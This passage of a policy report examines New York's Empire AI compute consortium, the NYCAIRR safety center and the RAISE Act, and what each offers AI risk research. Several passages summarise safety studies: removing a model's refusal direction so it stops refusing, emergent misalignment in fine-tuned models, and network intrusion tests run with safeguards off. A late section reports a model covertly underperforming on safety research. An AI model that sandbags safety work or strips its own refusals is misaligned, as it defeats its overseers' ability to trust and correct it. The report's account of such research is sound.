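In July 2026 Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses discretionary state permits for new data centers while New York writes environmental and power-grid standards for them. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the order covers data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more but exempts research and education facilities, including Empire AI by name. Construction of the permanent building could therefore start in November, as Obando (2026) reported in *Gilbane breaks ground on $74.5M Empire AI New York data center*.

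The exemption may have made no practical difference. A rack of 72 GPUs like Beta's draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so at the minimum size HR&A Advisors expected, Gamma would need only 3 or 4 megawatts. Empire AI also plans to run on hydropower and use its waste heat to warm campus buildings.

### Does public compute strengthen the technology companies?

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who became president of the messaging service Signal, has argued that public compute schemes can strengthen AI companies. Academics can't afford the largest training runs, so their labs compete for access to the companies' infrastructure, which puts their neutrality at risk. In Whittaker's view, the usual remedies largely consist of the government paying the same companies to give academics access. This gives the companies more control and leads researchers to see corporate infrastructure as the normal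 way to do AI.

Whittaker's criticism applies much more to a program that buys cloud computing than to Empire AI, which runs its own machine. Grant told HR&A Advisors that without Empire AI, the team would have relied on a commercial cloud such as Amazon's or Google's. So Empire AI has probably kept at least some research and grant money away from those companies.

Empire AI still buys from NVIDIA. Beta uses NVIDIA's chips and software, and Empire AI's users can attend NVIDIA's training sessions. Buying chips has an important advantage over renting them, because NVIDIA can't raise the price of chips already in Buffalo or choose which projects run on them. But the consortium will need new chips for Gamma and every later upgrade, and NVIDIA dominates that market.

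Researchers also depend on the companies' models. Solmaz's team uses Alpha to run AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and Grant's project tries to improve on AlphaFold's predictions. They can do this on a public machine because DeepMind released the model.

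## Does public compute let academics study AI risks independently?

Empire AI lets academics study the risks of open-weight models and of small models they train themselves. Neither Empire AI nor New York's AI safety law gives them access to the inner workings of OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest systems, so the state's new testing center, NYCAIRR, will need those companies' cooperation for an important part of its job.

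### How NYCAIRR came about

Governor Hochul announced the center on January 21, 2026. The $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate, was the largest academic gift in the university's history, and SUNY's $25 million was capital funding. According to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), the center would be the first independent AI research center at any American public university. Hochul said it would give New Yorkers confidence in AI "particularly in public sector applications," which is quite different from testing frontier models.

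By the launch on November 10, the plan had grown from a Binghamton center into a statewide network of more than 80 researchers. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research, are the interim co-directors. Wing wants the center to protect individuals and society from AI's risks (Keswani, 2026, *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*).

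Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) reports that the center will "employ" about 80 scientists, but they will stay at their own institutions. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* says the $30 million gift covers leadership, researchers and research activities. Divided among 80 people, the gift comes to $375,000 each, perhaps two years of salary and expenses, so it probably couldn't pay all of them for long. The state is also providing operating support.

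The center's main task is to evaluate the safety and security of the most advanced models and to develop tools and standards that other researchers and policymakers can use. Its research areas range from mathematical proofs about how a system will behave to hardware security and biosecurity, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*. Morrisett's examples were preventing AI agents from escaping the restricted environments they run in and determining how to evaluate companies' safeguards. Wing wants new techniques for recognizing when swarms of autonomous agents are about to cause harm and stopping them in time, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026).

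Hochul was wrong to say these scientists would have "the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector," since Horizon in Texas is much larger than Beta.

The center doesn't seem to have published any research yet. In late November, Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* listed four press releases and no findings. This is unsurprising, since the center has interim leaders and a temporary home, and held its first summit the same week it launched.

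### What the RAISE Act gives the center

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Those companies must:

- file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it at least every two years;
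- publish a safety framework, which explains how they manage severe risks;
- publish information about their models;
- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic spent $3 million on computing about every 40 minutes this summer, so the fines alone are unlikely to worry it. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer also can't operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which is a stronger incentive.

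A new state office called DIGIT (the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) will collect the statements and oversee incident reporting. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office made its first full-time hire only in September. The attorney general has since set up a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

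DIGIT could clearly use technical help, and NYCAIRR will work with it at the state's request, but it is less clear how formal NYCAIRR's role will be. Hell Gate reports that the center's researchers will assess the companies' safety frameworks, while the Politico article quoted by Slashdot reports only that Hochul's office hopes they will.

None of the duties listed above requires a company to let NYCAIRR test a model. The bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The final version also lacks the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. So NYCAIRR can read a company's account of its safeguards, but it needs the company's help to check much of it.

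This could change, as the state can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, though these would probably produce more documents rather than access to models. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that Hochul also plans to propose further AI safety laws in the coming weeks. A right for qualified researchers to test frontier models would help NYCAIRR much more than additional GPUs would.

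### What risk research needs

How much Empire AI helps depends on what is stopping a particular study from happening.

| Research | Main requirement | Can Empire AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the internals of an open-weight model | GPUs with enough memory | Yes |
| Training small models to test a safety hypothesis | Thousands of GPU-hours | Yes |
| Replicating a published result | Compute, and the original methods or data | Only the compute |
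| Testing a closed model as customers use it | An account and a modest budget | No |
| Testing a closed model without its safeguards | The company's permission | No |
| Studying how a company trained its model | Access inside the company | No |

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. It found that one pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether a model refused a harmful request. Suppressing the pattern made the models stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests. The researchers could not have shown this by sending questions to a company's chatbot, because they had to read and alter the models' internal activity.

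Empire AI can support this kind of work on much larger models. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, takes up about 1 terabyte and fits on eight Beta GPUs. Even a starting allocation at Columbia covers that many GPUs for a few days.

Kilian Weinberger's group at Cornell, which uses Alpha, works on controlling what language models produce. In *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (2024), which appeared before Alpha started running, Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, including Weinberger, trained a model to draft a rough plan for the text, which then steers an ordinary language model, for example away from toxic language. To control a new attribute, a researcher only has to train a simple classifier to recognize it. Academics can do this research without any company's permission because they build the models themselves.

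Training models from scratch takes more compute. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving text about biological threats out of the training data would make an open-weight model safer. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on roughly 550 billion tokens each, with and without the dangerous text. The filtered models were much harder to retrain for harmful purposes, but they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

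Training one of these models would take about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, by the estimate used earlier. That would occupy all of Beta for about 22 hours and use roughly 12,700 service units, less than 2% of one institution's annual allocation. A professor with four GPUs would need more than two months for each model, and the experiment needs several. Empire AI probably helps most with this kind of safety research.

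### Where access matters more than compute

A company's model can be open to some kinds of research and closed to others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers needed hardly any compute of their own, but they could do the experiment only because OpenAI sold the service.

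Turner, Soligo and colleagues then reproduced the effect in open-weight models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). One model had only half a billion parameters, so anyone with a GPU could study the effect. But studying what had changed inside GPT-4o required access to the model's internals, which OpenAI's researchers had and outsiders didn't. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers identified patterns of activity in GPT-4o that were associated with a toxic character and became stronger in the misbehaving versions.

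The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also did cheap research that required special access. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. No defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, about a third of what a Columbia researcher pays for ten days on four Beta GPUs.

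Almost any university could afford that. But the institute tested the models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do. An academic with a normal account would partly have been measuring how often the models refused to help, and could easily have underestimated what they could do.

Researchers can't answer some questions even with full access to a finished model. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as research to make AI more capable. Outsiders could probably have measured that difference. OpenAI could also examine the model's training, and found that the difference grew during reinforcement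 learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, but it didn't find the exact cause.

The same report shows a weakness in studying substitutes for frontier models. OpenAI found essentially no difference in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If academics had studied a model of that generation, they could have run a sound study and still missed the problem. The best open-weight models usually lag behind the best closed ones, so a good result on an open-weight model may not apply to the systems NYCAIRR most wants to understand.

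### Legal protection for outside researchers

Safety researchers may need to get around a model's safeguards, but companies' terms of service often forbid this, so researchers who try risk a suspended account or a lawsuit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls on companies to protect people who test their systems in good faith. It also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared way to circulate the reports, because a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models.

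European policy comes much closer than the RAISE Act to providing the access NYCAIRR needs. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories generally promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. However, each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so no academic can claim this access as a right.

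*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues that outsiders can verify a company's safety claims only with deep, secure access to information the company doesn't publish. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a short review of particular systems to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. NYCAIRR couldn't do such an audit with only public models and published frameworks.

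Even a company willing to let academics study its best model is unlikely to copy it onto a cluster shared by ten institutions, since theft of the model could be disastrous. The company would probably let researchers connect to a version on its own machines, so Empire AI's GPUs would do little of the computing. The researchers could still use Empire AI to run simulated networks for the model to attack, or to analyze the model's answers.

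### Why owning the machine still matters

Companies can withdraw access as well as refuse it. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes how OpenAI announced in March 2023, with three days' notice, that it would shut off Codex, a model that about 100 academic papers had used. OpenAI restored access for researchers after they complained. Without that access, other scientists could not have repeated those experiments. If an experiment uses an open-weight model stored in Buffalo, scientists will still have the model in five years to repeat it.

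Owning the machine also lets academics study questions that a company might prefer to avoid, and publish the answers without its permission. This is a good reply to the compute-divide study's prediction that outside scrutiny would weaken, at least for research on open-weight models. A company that grants special access can attach conditions, such as a right to review the paper or a limit on which tests the researchers run, but it can't impose these on someone running a downloaded model on Beta.

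Academics still have to ask their own universities for computing time. If NYCAIRR's researchers use the ordinary allocations, they will join protein designers and climate scientists in an already long queue. But a university has much less reason than OpenAI to turn down a study that might embarrass the company.

### How independent is the center?

NYCAIRR's announced funding comes from donors and the state rather than from AI companies. Financial independence from those companies is the most important kind for a center that tests their models. Secunda's company, Bloomberg, uses AI in its products but doesn't build frontier models.

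The center also has ties to Empire AI, whose machine it will use. Secunda leads the center's donors and chairs Empire AI's board. Morrisett and Wing both hold senior posts at founding members of the consortium, and Morrisett has argued publicly for Empire AI since Alpha's launch. These ties could make the center too keen on research that needs a supercomputer, when some of its most useful work would need only a good agreement with a company and a few hundred dollars. They don't give any of the three a reason to go easy on OpenAI.

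The state is a more complicated sponsor because Hochul wants New York to attract AI companies and also wants evidence for regulating them. Either a reassuring finding or an alarming one could be politically inconvenient. The center also still needs the state's money. Binghamton University calls the $25 million capital investment "proposed" and says it is advocating for state funding to build a permanent home. SUNY has already attached a harmless condition to the capital funding, requiring Binghamton to align its branding more closely with the SUNY name and logo. The researchers' best protection from political pressure may be that they keep their posts at many universities, several of them private.

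The center also plans to work with industry, and it invited industry partners to its first summit, according to Binghamton University's *Fall Summit*. The center will have to cooperate with companies to some extent if it wants access to closed models. That cooperation would be easier to trust if the center published rules for it, especially on whether the center can accept companies' money and whether a company can delay or edit findings about its own model.

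Checking the center's own work could also be difficult. The University at Buffalo's rules don't let external collaborators use Empire AI's clusters, so a researcher in California couldn't rerun a NYCAIRR experiment on Beta, even as a guest of the original team. This hardly matters for small experiments, provided the center publishes its code and data. But if an experiment took all of Beta for a week, few outsiders would have a comparable machine to rerun it on, and many of those who did would work for the companies the center is supposed to check.
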